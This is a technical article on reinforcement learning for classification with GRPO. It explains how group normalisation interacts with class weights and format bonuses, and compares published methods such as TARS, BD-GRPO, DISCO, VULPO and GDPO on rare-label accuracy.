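Multiplying the weight by ten raises the advantage of a correct answer by only 6%. The squared advantages of eight rollouts must add up to 8, and the two correct rollouts already contribute 5.36 when the weight is 1. They can contribute at most 6, and only if the wrong and malformed rollouts have equal advantages. Each correct rollout would then have an advantage of √3, or about 1.732, and a weight of 10 brings it close to that limit.

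The incentive to follow the format changes much more. The gap between a wrong rollout and a malformed one is the bonus divided by the standard deviation, 0.5/σ, and in this group

σ² = 0.1875w² + 0.03125w + 0.0273.

When w is large, the first term dominates and σ grows almost in proportion to w. The bonus is still worth half a point, but normalisation divides it by a σ nearly nine times as large as before.

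With the inverse-frequency weights from the running example, the gap is 1.62 on harmless messages and 0.11 on harmful ones. A mixed group like this one therefore puts about 14 times less pressure on the model to follow the format when the message is harmful, even though the developer meant the weights to emphasise accuracy on harmful messages. This would matter most if the model also breaks the format more often on rare messages.

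The class weight's effect depends on which outcomes the group contains. If none of the eight rollouts is correct, the weight multiplies only zeros, so in a group of seven wrong answers and one malformed output, the malformed one gets an advantage of −2.65 whatever the weight. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) proves more generally that if n−1 rollouts in a group of n have equal rewards and the other has a different reward, that rollout's advantage is plus or minus √(n−1).

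Whether the weight cancels also depends on what it multiplies. If the developer multiplies the whole reward by w, including the format bonus, the weight cancels however many reward levels there are. Normalising the accuracy and format rewards separately, as in *MO-GRPO* (2025), would also cancel it, because the scale of each term then has no effect (see "Combining the two terms"). But weights on individual findings within an answer, such as those in the F1 reward for chest X-ray reports, do not cancel, because two rollouts for the same X-ray can report different findings, so the weights change their rewards by different amounts.

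### Where a weight survives

To have its intended effect, a class weight must be applied where dividing by the group's standard deviation does not cancel it. The table shows the four main options. In it, r_i is the unweighted accuracy reward (0 or 1), and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward within the group. The last two columns give the advantage of a correct rollout when two of the eight rollouts in the group are correct.

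| Where the weight enters | Advantage | Harmful, w = 10 | Harmless, w = 0.526 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, with standard GRPO | (w r_i − w m) / (w σ) | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Reward, centred but not divided | w (r_i − m) | 7.5 | 0.39 |
| Advantage, after normalisation | w (r_i − m) / σ | 17.3 | 0.91 |
| Sampling of prompts | (r_i − m) / σ | 1.73, drawn 19 times as often | 1.73 |
| Reward, with a batch-wide scale | w (r_i − m) / s | 6.79 | 0.36 |

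The batch-wide scale s is the root mean square of all the centred, weighted rewards in a training step. The figures in that row assume that the step has two harmful and 30 harmless messages, and that every group has two correct rollouts. All four remedies restore the 19 to 1 ratio between the classes, and therefore the 5% threshold.

**Centring without dividing** is the smallest change, because the weight stays in the reward. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form of GRPO and describes it as recent practice. This method comes closest to the objective the developer specified, because the average update points in the direction that raises the average weighted reward, which for inverse-frequency weights is balanced accuracy. An unweighted format bonus also keeps its value, so a malformed response scores half a point less than a wrong one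 for both classes.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also removes the extra emphasis on prompts with very high or very low success rates. A lone correct rollout among eight has an unweighted advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65. If the model rarely recognises harmful messages, part of the class weight only makes up for this loss.

**Weighting the advantage** keeps that emphasis and applies the class weight as well. Matrenok and colleagues recommend this for their own multiplier when the standard deviation stays in the formula. Plyusov and colleagues' focal weight, described earlier, also multiplies the advantage. *TARS* (Park, Kim and Ro, 2026) applies its class weight in the same way to recognise rare species and crop pests (see "What upweighting rare labels has achieved"). The weight multiplies the message's whole contribution to the reward part of the loss. Because it is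 positive, it doesn't change which rollouts training reinforces or when clipping applies.

That contribution includes the format bonus. In the example with three reward levels, multiplying the advantages for an accuracy reward of 1 by the class weight gives the malformed rollout −13.9 if the message is harmful and −0.73 if it is harmless. The weight weakened the format pressure on harmful messages when it was inside the reward, but when it multiplies the advantages, it strengthens that pressure and the pressure for a correct label by the same factor.

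If the loss includes a KL penalty, weighting the advantage does not change that penalty, so the model is freer to move away from its starting behaviour on messages with a large weight. This suggests applying the weight by leaving the advantage alone and dividing the KL coefficient by w for each message. Matrenok and colleagues show that, for an objective that combines average reward with a KL penalty, this has the same optimum as multiplying the reward by w. They offer it as an option for GRPO, but it cannot be used in the many runs that have no KL penalty.

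**Sampling** changes how often each message appears. To reproduce the weights, the developer draws each message with probability proportional to w, so half of the messages drawn are harmful. A step with 32 prompts then has 16 harmful messages on average instead of 1.6. This has roughly the same average effect as weighting the advantages, but it spreads the effect over many steps instead of concentrating it in the few harmful messages that happen to be drawn.

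The drawback of balanced sampling is that it repeats the rare examples often. With 16 draws per step from only 50 harmful messages, each one comes up about every three steps, while a given harmless message comes up about every 59. The model may start to memorise the rare examples. It also gets less practice on common ones for the same amount of computation, which Park and colleagues suggest is why balanced sampling gave weaker overall results in their tests.

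**A batch-wide scale** divides every advantage in a training step by the same number, which still controls the overall size of the update but preserves the ratios between advantages. Lin and colleagues adopted it to protect their own weight, which is larger when the model also answers correctly about altered versions of the same photograph. They point out that a separate scale for each group would have cancelled this weight.

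However, it preserves them only within a step. If a step contains no harmful messages, s falls from 1.10 to 0.23, and a correct answer on a harmless message gets +1.73 instead of +0.36. In such steps, about one in five, harmless messages have nearly five times their usual influence. Including a similar number of harmful messages in every step would avoid most of the problem.

Multiplying the advantages by a class weight doesn't help when all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, because the advantages are all zero. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limit and start from a model that supervised fine-tuning has already taught to recognise some of the rare classes. On their dataset of squirrel species, 59% of the prompts for the rarest classes produced both right and wrong answers at the start of reinforcement learning. For the other 41%, a class weight of any size would initially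 have had no effect. Balanced sampling at least gives the model more attempts at rare messages, and so more chances to produce a first correct answer.

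## What upweighting rare labels has achieved

In 2019, Lin and colleagues used class-weighted rewards to train ordinary classifiers, with no group normalisation to cancel the weights. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tried related ideas on language models trained with GRPO or close variants. Each applies its weights or quotas where normalisation can't cancel them. Giving rare classes more influence mostly helped, though the gains are less certain than they appear from the headline figures.

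### Groups without a training signal

A group of rollouts gives GRPO no learning signal when they all earn the same reward, whether they are all correct or all wrong, because the group contains no better answer to reinforce.

Such groups are especially common in classification, because there are only a few possible labels and a model that leans towards one tends to repeat it in every rollout. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how common they are in three tasks with long documents. The model had to decide whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a statement, whether a conference accepted a paper given its reviews, and whether a hospital would readmit a discharged patient. It was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning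 on a larger model's reasoning. The table gives the percentage of training examples with each outcome when the model produced eight rollouts per example.

| Task | Share of rarest label | All eight wrong | Mixed | All eight right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 11 | 5.3 | 18.8 | 75.8 |
| Paper acceptance | 37 | 8.6 | 21.9 | 69.5 |
| Readmission | 22 | 14.6 | 28.5 | 57.0 |

A random batch of 16 patients would therefore contain four or five groups with any training signal. Their method, balanced dynamic GRPO or BD-GRPO, fills the batch with mixed groups in four steps:

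1. Draw six times as many prompts as the batch needs, with an equal share from each class.
2. Generate eight rollouts for each prompt.
3. Discard every group whose rewards are all equal.
4. Keep the first remaining groups in each class until it reaches its quota, which is eight per class for two labels. If a class falls short, fill the gap with random prompts from that class.

The quotas apply after the filter because a batch with equal numbers of patients from each class can still produce an unbalanced update. For example, a batch might have eight readmitted patients and eight others, but six mixed groups from one class and two from the other. Zhou, Chen and colleagues report that with balanced batches and no filter, the model swung between over-predicting one class and the other.

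The filter takes a lot of compute, since each step generates 768 rollouts and keeps 128. Even so, BD-GRPO reached its best balanced accuracy three to five times faster in real time than the version without the filter. Rollouts can run in parallel, but updates must run one after another, so generating extra rollouts to make each update more useful can save time.

### Collapse to the majority label

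To test the quotas, Zhou, Chen and colleagues kept the filter but drew prompts without regard to class. On the readmission task, the resulting model predicted readmission for only 6% of patients, although the true rate was 22%. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.620 before reinforcement learning to 0.586 afterward, compared with 0.652 for BD-GRPO.

The published scores for the 1,000 test patients contain enough information to work out roughly what changed.

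| | Readmitted patients found | Other patients labelled correctly | Plain accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 43% | 82% | 73% | 0.620 |
| BD-GRPO | 40% | 89% | 78% | 0.652 |
| Filter without class quotas | 18% | 97% | 80% | 0.586 |

The collapsed model has the highest plain accuracy of the three, which fits the way GRPO reinforces whichever label is more likely to be correct. A patient whose record gives no useful clue has the average 22% chance of readmission, so training steadily makes the model less likely to predict the rare label. With equal quotas, half of the patients in each batch are readmitted, so training pushes the model towards neither label and its predictions can depend on the clues in the record.

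BD-GRPO did not improve recall on the rare class either. The trained model identified slightly fewer readmitted patients than it had before reinforcement learning, and its higher macro-F1 came from fewer false alarms. The supervised stage had already repeated the rare examples until the classes were equal in size, so the quotas preserved an existing correction.

Imbalance alone doesn't cause a collapse. The rarest label in the contract task makes up only 11% of the data, yet removing the quotas changed macro-F1 from 0.851 to 0.857. This is probably because the text of a contract usually makes the answer clear, so there are few uncertain cases in which the label favoured by the reward could matter. On paper acceptance, where the classes are closer in size, macro-F1 was 0.825 with quotas and 0.823 without. All these results come from one random seed, so only the readmission collapse is large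 enough to take seriously.

### Weighting by rarity and error

A developer can also leave the sampling alone and make each rare example count for more. TARS (tailness-aware advantage rescaling), the method of Park and colleagues, multiplies the advantage by a weight that depends on how rare a class is and how badly the model does on it. The raw score for class c, which they call its tailness, is

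t_c = ((n̄ / n_c) × err_c)^γ,

where n_c is the number of training images that contain the class, n̄ is the average of that number over all classes, and err_c is the error rate of the supervised model on the class. The exponent γ was 0.75 for classification and 1 for detection, which means locating objects as well as naming them. The weight is then

w_c = max(1, t_c / median tailness).

In the squirrel dataset, the average species has 139 training images. A species with 14 images has a tailness of about 3.3 if the model misidentifies half of them, but only about 0.6 if it misidentifies one in twenty. A rare species therefore gets much less extra weight if it is easy to recognise.

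The maximum in the formula stops any class's weight from falling below the ordinary GRPO weight. When Park and colleagues removed this floor, classes with low tailness lost 0.6 points relative to the supervised model instead of gaining 1.2. Accuracy also fell on classes with high tailness, even though their weights had not changed.

The formula suits datasets with many classes. With two labels, the median is normally the average of the two scores, so neither weight can exceed 2. For the invented Model A, which misses 40% of harmful messages, TARS would give "harmful" a weight of 1.97 and "harmless" a weight of 1, whereas inverse-frequency weights would have a ratio of 19 to 1. A developer with two labels would need a different way to scale the scores.

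Park and colleagues tested TARS on a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, which had to write the name of a squirrel, damselfly, bird or crop pest without a list of options. They used no format bonus because the supervised model already produced valid output. The next table compares methods that start from the same supervised model. Each cell gives the score on rare classes, then on all classes. Rare classes have fewer than 20 training images, or fewer than five for birds. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for pests, where they are F1.

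| | Squirrels | Damselflies | Birds | Pests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 42.9 / 57.4 | 43.5 / 57.0 | 65.8 / 78.2 | 23.8 / 48.9 |
| Plain GRPO | 42.1 / 59.3 | 43.0 / 57.0 | 67.9 / 79.2 | 23.5 / 49.8 |
| TARS | 48.4 / 62.7 | 46.4 / 59.0 | 70.7 / 79.9 | 27.7 / 50.7 |
| GRPO with balanced sampling | 52.4 / 62.0 | 47.8 / 57.5 | 71.3 / 79.3 | 31.2 / 49.6 |

Plain GRPO slightly reduced performance on rare classes in three of the four datasets, while TARS improved it in all four. On the pest dataset, rare-class precision rose from 23.6% with plain GRPO to 30.2% with TARS, and recall rose from 24.4% to 27.3%. This is encouraging because giving a rare class extra weight often raises recall but lowers precision.

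Some of the differences are small in absolute terms. The squirrel percentages are consistent with a test set of three photographs per species, or 108 in all, including 42 of rare species (the supervised model's 42.9%, for instance, is 18 out of 42). The lead of TARS over plain GRPO on rare squirrels would then be fewer than three photographs. Averaging the scores over three training runs reduces the effect of chance in training but not in the choice of test photographs. TARS also beat plain GRPO on rare classes from each of four supervised starting points on each of the four datasets, which is stronger evidence, although those 16 comparisons share the same test images.

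The alternative starting points also allow a comparison with supervised methods for handling imbalance, such as weighting the loss by class or sampling the classes equally often. The table gives the rare-class scores.

| Supervised stage | Reinforcement learning | Squirrels | Damselflies | Birds | Pests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | TARS | 48.4 | 46.4 | 70.7 | 27.7 |
| Class-weighted | None | 45.2 | 44.9 | 69.2 | 28.4 |
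| Class-weighted | TARS | 49.2 | 48.3 | 72.0 | 39.0 |
| Balanced sampling | None | 54.8 | 43.5 | 73.9 | 37.3 |
| Balanced sampling | TARS | 60.3 | 51.7 | 76.0 | 40.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning followed by TARS beat class-weighted fine-tuning on three of the four datasets. But the supervised class weights were mild, and stronger ones might have done better. The weights used were proportional to n_c^(−0.25), so a class 100 times rarer than another got about three times its weight. An exponent of −0.75 gives a ratio of about 32, before accounting for the error rate.

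Supervised fine-tuning with balanced sampling, without reinforcement learning, beat ordinary fine-tuning followed by TARS on three of the four datasets. A developer who already has correct labels can start with balanced sampling, since it takes less compute. Adding TARS after it still gained between 2.1 and 8.2 points and gave the best rare-class score on every dataset.

The error rates in the formula come from the training images, which the supervised model has already seen. A model that has memorised its few photographs of a rare species will appear to recognise it, and the species will lose much of its extra weight. Park and colleagues suspect something similar in a variant that updates the error rates during training. That variant scored 46.8% on rare squirrels, compared with 48.4% for fixed rates, though the difference is less than one photograph out of 42.

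### How large the weight should be

Inverse-frequency weights are the natural choice for balanced accuracy, but they may be too strong in practice. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, compared them with two alternatives. Their method gives extra weight to rare domains, meaning kinds of task, and not to rare labels. The four domains were mathematics, open-domain questions, multi-step reasoning questions and the classification of film reviews. Each training set had 4,000 prompts, with 75% from one domain and about 8.3% from each of the others. If p_d is the share of prompts from domain d, the three weights are

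- logarithmic: w_d = log(1 + 1/p_d),
- squared logarithmic: w_d = [log(1 + 1/p_d)]²,
- inverse: w_d = 1/p_d.

DISCO multiplies the rewards by this weight and subtracts the group's mean. It does not divide by the standard deviation, in order to preserve the weight's effect. All three versions also divide the reward by the share of correct rollouts in the group, so that difficult prompts count for more.

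Averaged over three small models and the four skewed training sets, the logarithmic weights scored 0.97 points higher than the inverse weights and 1.27 points higher than the squared ones. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a gentler correction that keeps training stable. However, the three formulas tested only about two different strengths of correction. With these shares, a rare domain gets 3.0 times the weight of the common one under the logarithmic formula, 9.0 times under the inverse formula and 9.2 times under the squared formula.

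The advantage also comes mostly from one model.

| Model | Logarithmic | Squared logarithmic | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.80 | 47.14 | 47.33 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.91 | 64.79 | 64.83 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.94 | 24.92 | 25.58 |

On the two Qwen models, logarithmic weights scored less than half a point higher than inverse ones. The Llama scores vary widely between training sets, and inverse weights scored about three points higher than logarithmic ones when open-domain questions dominated the training set. These results are a reason to try a milder weight, but they don't show that milder weights are better in general.

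It is also unclear how much the domain weights contribute. The full method beat plain GRPO on five of six models, with the largest gain, 4.4 points, on Qwen3-0.6B. It raised that model's accuracy on film reviews from 57.9% to 82.6% when most of the training data was open-domain questions. But in a separate test on three models, using the domain weights without the difficulty weights changed average accuracy by −0.26, +0.02 and +0.69 points relative to plain GRPO.

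Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, is a closer comparison for DISCO than plain GRPO because, like DISCO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also omits the usual adjustment for response length. Compared with Dr. GRPO's scores, the domain weights alone changed accuracy by −1.23, +0.14 and +1.01 points, an average of about −0.03.

Another reason for caution in applying these results to labels is that a model can tell from the prompt whether it faces a mathematics problem or a film review, but the correct label is hidden from it. A domain weight therefore affects how much the model learns about each task but not which answer is best, and setting it too high wastes training on a small task. A class weight also changes which answer earns more when the model is unsure (see "What a class-weighted accuracy reward asks for"), so setting it too high produces false alarms.

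Park and colleagues partly tested upweighting rare labels by treating each class as a domain in DISCO. Rare-class scores were 0.6 to 2.8 points higher than with plain GRPO. The score across all classes was higher on squirrels and damselflies but lower on birds and pests.

Li, Yu and Wang (2025), in *VULPO*, varied the weight on a label directly. Their model examines C and C++ code for security flaws. The data pair each vulnerable function with its repaired version, so the two labels are equally common. "Vulnerable" gets extra weight because it is harder to get right, as the model must identify the particular flaw. The researchers found that under equal rewards the model drifted towards the easier answer that the code is safe. *VULPO* subtracts the group's mean reward, again without dividing by the standard deviation, and then multiplies the advantages for vulnerable code by the label weight.

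With a low weight, the model remained cautious and missed many flaws. A moderate weight gave the best results on a strict test that requires correct verdicts on both versions of a function. Performance fell with a high weight, and Li and colleagues suggest that the model came to rely on a narrow set of highly rewarded patterns. They also report that overly aggressive weighting led to false positives. They recommend setting the weight according to the task's difficulty and the initial accuracy gap between the two labels, so the best value for one model may not suit another.

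In a separate comparison, adding the label weight raised F1 from 36.7% to 38.5%. When the reward also gave extra weight to difficult samples, the label weight raised F1 from 37.3% to 40.1%.

F1 makes the overall improvement look larger than other measures do. The supervised model had an F1 of 28.3%, and the full method, which also rewards locating and explaining the flaw, reached 40.1%. The scores for pairs of functions imply that recall on vulnerable code rose from 17% to 28%, while false alarms on repaired code rose from 5% to 12%. Balanced accuracy therefore rose only from 56.0% to 58.2%. Much of the change was that the model reported flaws more often, and its ability to tell vulnerable code from repaired code improved less. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed flaw is compared with a false alarm.

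### Weighting compared with resampling

On average, weighting and resampling can apply the same correction, but they behave differently when the model almost never gives the right answer on a rare class. In the moderation example, if the model answers "harmful" in only 0.2% of rollouts on harmful messages, a group of eight rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct answer. A step of 32 randomly sampled prompts includes 1.6 harmful messages on average, so 100 steps would produce two or three harmful groups with a training signal. A class weight of 10 makes each of these groups count ten times as much but doesn't increase their number.

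Balanced sampling draws 16 harmful messages per step and would produce about 25 such groups in 100 steps, each with an ordinary advantage. The total push towards "harmful" on those messages is about the same, but an early success makes later successes more likely.

If the model's probability of producing the correct answer is effectively zero, neither weighting nor resampling works. The weight multiplies advantages of zero, and resampling only produces more groups with no signal. BD-GRPO's filter would discard all of these groups, and the random prompts that replace them would be no better. Supervised fine-tuning can solve this problem because it trains the model directly on the correct answer, so the model doesn't have to sample it first.

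Li and colleagues tested how much supervised fine-tuning is useful before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning applied directly to Qwen3-4B gave much worse results than the same training after one to three epochs of supervised fine-tuning on vulnerability reasoning. Further epochs reduced the benefit, particularly when the model had eight attempts at each pair. They suspect that the model relied too heavily on fixed patterns of reasoning to explore alternatives. Too much supervised training can therefore bring back the original problem, because less varied rollouts produce fewer mixed groups.

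Only Park and colleagues have directly compared TARS with balanced sampling within GRPO. Their figures show that balanced sampling did better on rare classes in all four benchmarks, by 0.6 to 4.0 points, although they claim this for only some of them. TARS had higher overall accuracy in all four, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. In the squirrel and damselfly benchmarks, each species seems to have the same number of test photographs, so overall accuracy equals balanced accuracy. TARS therefore appears to lose less on common species than balanced sampling does, but its overall lead of 0.7 points on squirrels amounts to less than one photograph in 108.

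Two further tests had similar results, with one exception. On squirrels, with the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, balanced sampling beat TARS on rare species, 59.5% to 57.1%, but TARS did better overall, 71.3% to 68.5%. On a set of plant diseases, TARS led on both, with an F1 of 24.0 against 22.0 for rare classes and 27.8 against 27.4 for all classes.

These comparisons don't separate the effect of the method from the effect of how strongly it corrects the imbalance. Balanced sampling removed the imbalance completely, while TARS used a partial correction for classification and took error rates into account. Sampling rare classes more often, but still less often than common ones, might have kept most of the rare-class gain with less harm to the common classes. Park and colleagues did not report testing this, or combining balanced sampling with advantage weights during reinforcement learning.

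The other studies leave larger gaps. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try oversampling rare domains. Zhou, Chen and colleagues balanced the sampling but did not try class weights, which might also have prevented the collapse on the readmission task. Li and colleagues had equal numbers of both labels, so their results concern a difficult label, not a rare one. None of the four studies compares weighting with resampling on a two-label text task, or compares either method with adjusting the threshold after training, which has matched or beaten weighted training in supervised classifiers.

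## Combining the two terms

Rao and colleagues trained a claim checker with both terms in its reward, but few other designs seem to combine them. Park and colleagues used a class weight without a format bonus, and rewards modelled on *DeepSeek-R1* usually have the same value for every correct answer. Nobody seems to have varied the two terms independently, so arguments for combining them one way rather than another rely on arithmetic and on experiments with other pairs of rewards.

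### Ranking the four outcomes

A response can be right or wrong, and well-formed or malformed. Any rule for combining the terms ranks these four outcomes. GRPO keeps that ranking within each group, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the gaps between rewards but not the order of the rewards.

The usual rule is a weighted sum:

r = w_y × c + b × f,

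where c is 1 if the program extracts the correct label, f is 1 if the response is well-formed, and b is the format bonus.

Inverse-frequency weighting can make a right answer on the common class worth less than the format bonus. Suppose the message is harmless, so the class weight is 0.526, and the bonus is 1. With a lenient extractor, a malformed response with the right label earns 0.526, while a well-formed response with the wrong label earns 1. In a group with three of the first kind and five of the second, each right answer gets an advantage of −1.29 and each wrong one gets +0.77, so training makes false alarms more likely. Harmful messages don't have this problem, because a malformed response with the right label earns 10.

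To prevent this, the bonus must be smaller than the smallest class weight:

b < N / (K n_max),

where n_max is the number of examples of the most common label. Since n_max is less than N, the right-hand side is always above 1/K. A bonus of 0.5 is therefore safe with two labels, however unbalanced they are, and a bonus of 0.1 is safe with ten. If the bonus has several levels, b is the difference between its highest and lowest scores. The points-and-penalties bonus described earlier spans eight points, so it breaks the condition by a wide margin on harmless messages.

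The table gives the rewards for a harmless message under several rules.

| Rule | Right, well-formed | Right, malformed | Wrong, well-formed | Wrong, malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, lenient extractor, bonus 1 | 1.526 | 0.526 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum, lenient extractor, bonus 0.2 | 0.726 | 0.526 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Format gate, bonus 0.2 | 0.726 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Format gate, no bonus | 0.526 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
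| Bonus of 0.2 for right answers only, lenient extractor | 0.726 | 0.526 | 0 | 0 |

A format gate gives the accuracy reward only if the response is well-formed. Simply adding the accuracy reward and format bonus has the same effect if the answer extractor works only on well-formed responses. A strict extractor may therefore act as a gate even if the developer didn't write one.

The gate with a bonus ranks a well-formed wrong answer above a malformed right one, whatever the class weight. Whether that is a fault depends on what happens to malformed output in use. If the moderation software can detect it and query the model again, a malformed right answer requires one extra call, while a well-formed wrong label goes through unnoticed. That favours a small bonus with a lenient extractor. By the same reasoning, a malformed wrong answer does less harm than a well-formed one, but none of these rules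 reflects that. If the software can't recover from malformed output, the gate's ranking is more sensible.

### What a gate costs

Lee, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CARDEA*, trained a model to read X-ray images of the heart's arteries with a reward of this form:

R = 0.2 × format + [format > 0] × (0.8 × accuracy + v × box).

The bracket equals 1 if the format reward is positive and 0 otherwise. The format reward is 1 if the program can find and separate both the reasoning and the answer. For classification, the accuracy reward is 1 for the correct class, with no class weight. A malformed response therefore earns 0, a well-formed but incorrect response earns 0.2, and a well-formed and correct response earns 1.

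The last term rewards the model for marking a region of the image during its reasoning, which lets a doctor check what the model relied on. Its weight v is 1.2 for diagnoses based on a whole set of images and 0 for tasks on a single view. This term has its own gate and applies only when the diagnosis is right. Without that gate, a wrong diagnosis with a marked region would receive 1.4, more than the 1 for a right diagnosis without one. Lee and colleagues also define the ungated version for comparison.

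A gate makes the accuracy reward rare when a model seldom follows the format. Suppose a model labels 40% of its rollouts correctly and puts 5% in the required format, and that the two are independent. With a lenient extractor and no gate, 98% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. With the gate, only 2% of rollouts earn the accuracy reward, and 15% of groups contain at least one such rollout.

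In another 19% of groups, the only well-formed responses are wrong. The 0.2 bonus gives them the highest reward in their group, so GRPO discourages any correct labels among the malformed responses. Early in training, the gate would therefore reinforce only wrong answers in more groups than it would reward a right one. Removing the bonus avoids this, but the model can then learn the format only from responses that are both right and well-formed.

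Once the model follows the format 90% of the time, 97% of groups contain a rewarded right answer, so the gate does very little harm. The obvious remedy is to teach the format before reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues did this by fine-tuning their model in two supervised stages, the second on worked examples of reasoning with marked regions.

Average compliance can be high even when compliance on the rare class is low. If the model follows the format on 95% of harmless messages but only 30% of harmful ones, perhaps because the harmful ones are harder, the gate removes 70% of the accuracy rewards that the class weight was meant to increase. A developer using a gate should measure compliance separately for each label.

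### How a small bonus becomes a large push

When every rollout in a group has the right label, or every one has the wrong label, format is the only thing left to distinguish them. Suppose one of N rollouts is malformed and earns b less than the others. The gap b cancels, as it does for any reward with two levels, and the malformed rollout gets an advantage of

−√(N − 1),

and each of the others gets 1/√(N − 1). With eight rollouts the malformed one gets −2.65, and with 16 it gets −3.87, whether the bonus is 1 or 0.01. A strict extractor makes no difference here. It takes away the malformed rollout's accuracy reward as well, but a larger gap cancels in the same way.

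In the three document tasks of Zhou, Chen and colleagues, between 72% and 81% of groups contained only correct or only wrong answers. If 1% of rollouts on their contract task were malformed, regardless of the label, about 6% of all groups would contain rollouts that differ only in format, compared with 19% whose rollouts differ in the label. About a quarter of the groups with any training signal would then get that signal only from format.

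Filters that discard groups with equal rewards would keep these groups, because one malformed response makes the total rewards unequal. To select groups that help the model learn about labels, a filter has to compare the accuracy rewards alone.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that this kind of inflation can have severe consequences with a different auxiliary reward. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. Success earned 10 and failure earned 0. At each step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. These rewards could add up to at most 0.1 over a whole task, so they seemed harmless next to the 10 for success.

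When all the attempts in a group failed, however, the prediction reward supplied most of the remaining variation, and normalisation scaled it up. Every ALFWorld run that kept this reward under ordinary normalisation collapsed. The agents ended up in situations where they could predict almost everything but completed almost no tasks. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the inflated advantages reached between 7 and 9 each time, with no trend. Final success rates were 0% or 1%. Advantages could grow this large because the software normalised over every step of every attempt, up to about 200 values at once. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of training without the prediction reward. Skipping the groups in which every attempt failed helped only partly.

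This is strong evidence that a smaller coefficient doesn't fix the problem, but a format bonus is probably less dangerous. All of Wang's runs also had a 0.1 penalty for invalid actions, which resembles a format penalty and went through the same normalisation. The runs with this penalty but no prediction reward never collapsed.

Wang argues that the danger depends on how long a reward keeps varying within groups while it dominates the advantages. An all-or-nothing format bonus stops varying once every response is well-formed, and then it no longer affects the advantages. A graded bonus may never stop varying. If the bonus is the share of text inside the required pattern, responses with shares of 0.98 and 0.99 still differ, and when all responses in a group give the same label, normalisation turns that difference into full-sized advantages. The all-or-nothing bonus is therefore safer late in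 training, although it gives the model less to learn from at the start.

A developer could also limit the advantages directly. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) proposes a variant in which the size of a rollout's advantage doesn't depend on how many others in the group were right or wrong. The variant separates rollouts by correctness, so a developer would have to adapt it for format.

### Normalising each reward separately

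Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising each reward before adding them up. The algorithm, from the chip company NVIDIA, subtracts each reward's own group mean and divides by its own standard deviation:

A_i = α × (accuracy_i − its mean) / its standard deviation + β × (format_i − its mean) / its standard deviation,

where α and β set the priority of the two rewards. A second step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

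The GDPO paper gives an example with two rollouts per group, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1. The first rollout earns nothing in either group, while the second earns one reward in the first group and both in the second. GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups, using the sample standard deviation. With α and β equal to 1, GDPO assigns −0.71 and +0.71 in the first group but −1.41 and +1.41 in the second, before the batch step. GDPO therefore reinforces a response more strongly when it is better on both rewards than when it is better on only one.

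With equal priorities, GDPO produces no signal when three rollouts have equal totals for different reasons, such as two that earn only the first reward and one that earns only the second. One reward is high exactly when the other is low, so their normalised values are opposites and add up to zero. Liu, Dong and colleagues also claim that GDPO does produce a signal in this case.

As in *MO-GRPO*, separate normalisation cancels a class weight inside the accuracy reward. The developer can instead multiply the normalised accuracy term by w_y, so that α becomes the class weight. This restores the 5% threshold and is better than weighting the combined advantage because it leaves the format term unchanged. The batch step then divides everything by the same number, which preserves the 19 to 1 ratio within a training step.

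The same principle keeps a small format bonus from having a large effect. If all eight rollouts in a group give the same label and one is malformed, that rollout's advantage before the batch step is −0.265 with β = 0.1, instead of −2.65. Putting the 0.1 inside the format reward would have no effect, because normalization within the group would cancel it.

Even with equal priorities, training can reinforce wrong answers on the common label. For example, a group for a harmless message might contain two right answers, five well-formed wrong ones and one malformed response. With a class weight of 0.526 and β = 1, each well-formed wrong answer gets −0.30 from the accuracy term and +0.38 from the format term, so training slightly reinforces a false alarm because its tags are in place. With β = 0.5, the total is −0.11, and training discourages the false alarm.

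### Evidence for and against GDPO

The main format test of GDPO used tool calling, in which a model must choose the right function and fill in its parameters. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
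| GRPO without dividing | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures, but improved format by only 0.6 points on the larger model. The most surprising result is the 0% for GRPO without division by the standard deviation. A likely reason is that the correctness reward has a range six times as wide as the format reward's. Ordinary GRPO scales up the format reward in groups whose responses all get the same correctness reward. This inflation ruined Wang's agents, but it may be how this model learned the format, and it disappears without the division.

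This matters for class weights because leaving out the division is the simplest way to preserve them (see "When group normalisation cancels a class weight"). With a weight of 10 and a bonus of 0.5, accuracy on harmful messages would count 20 times as much as format. A developer who leaves out the division should check that the model still learns the format, or teach it beforehand.

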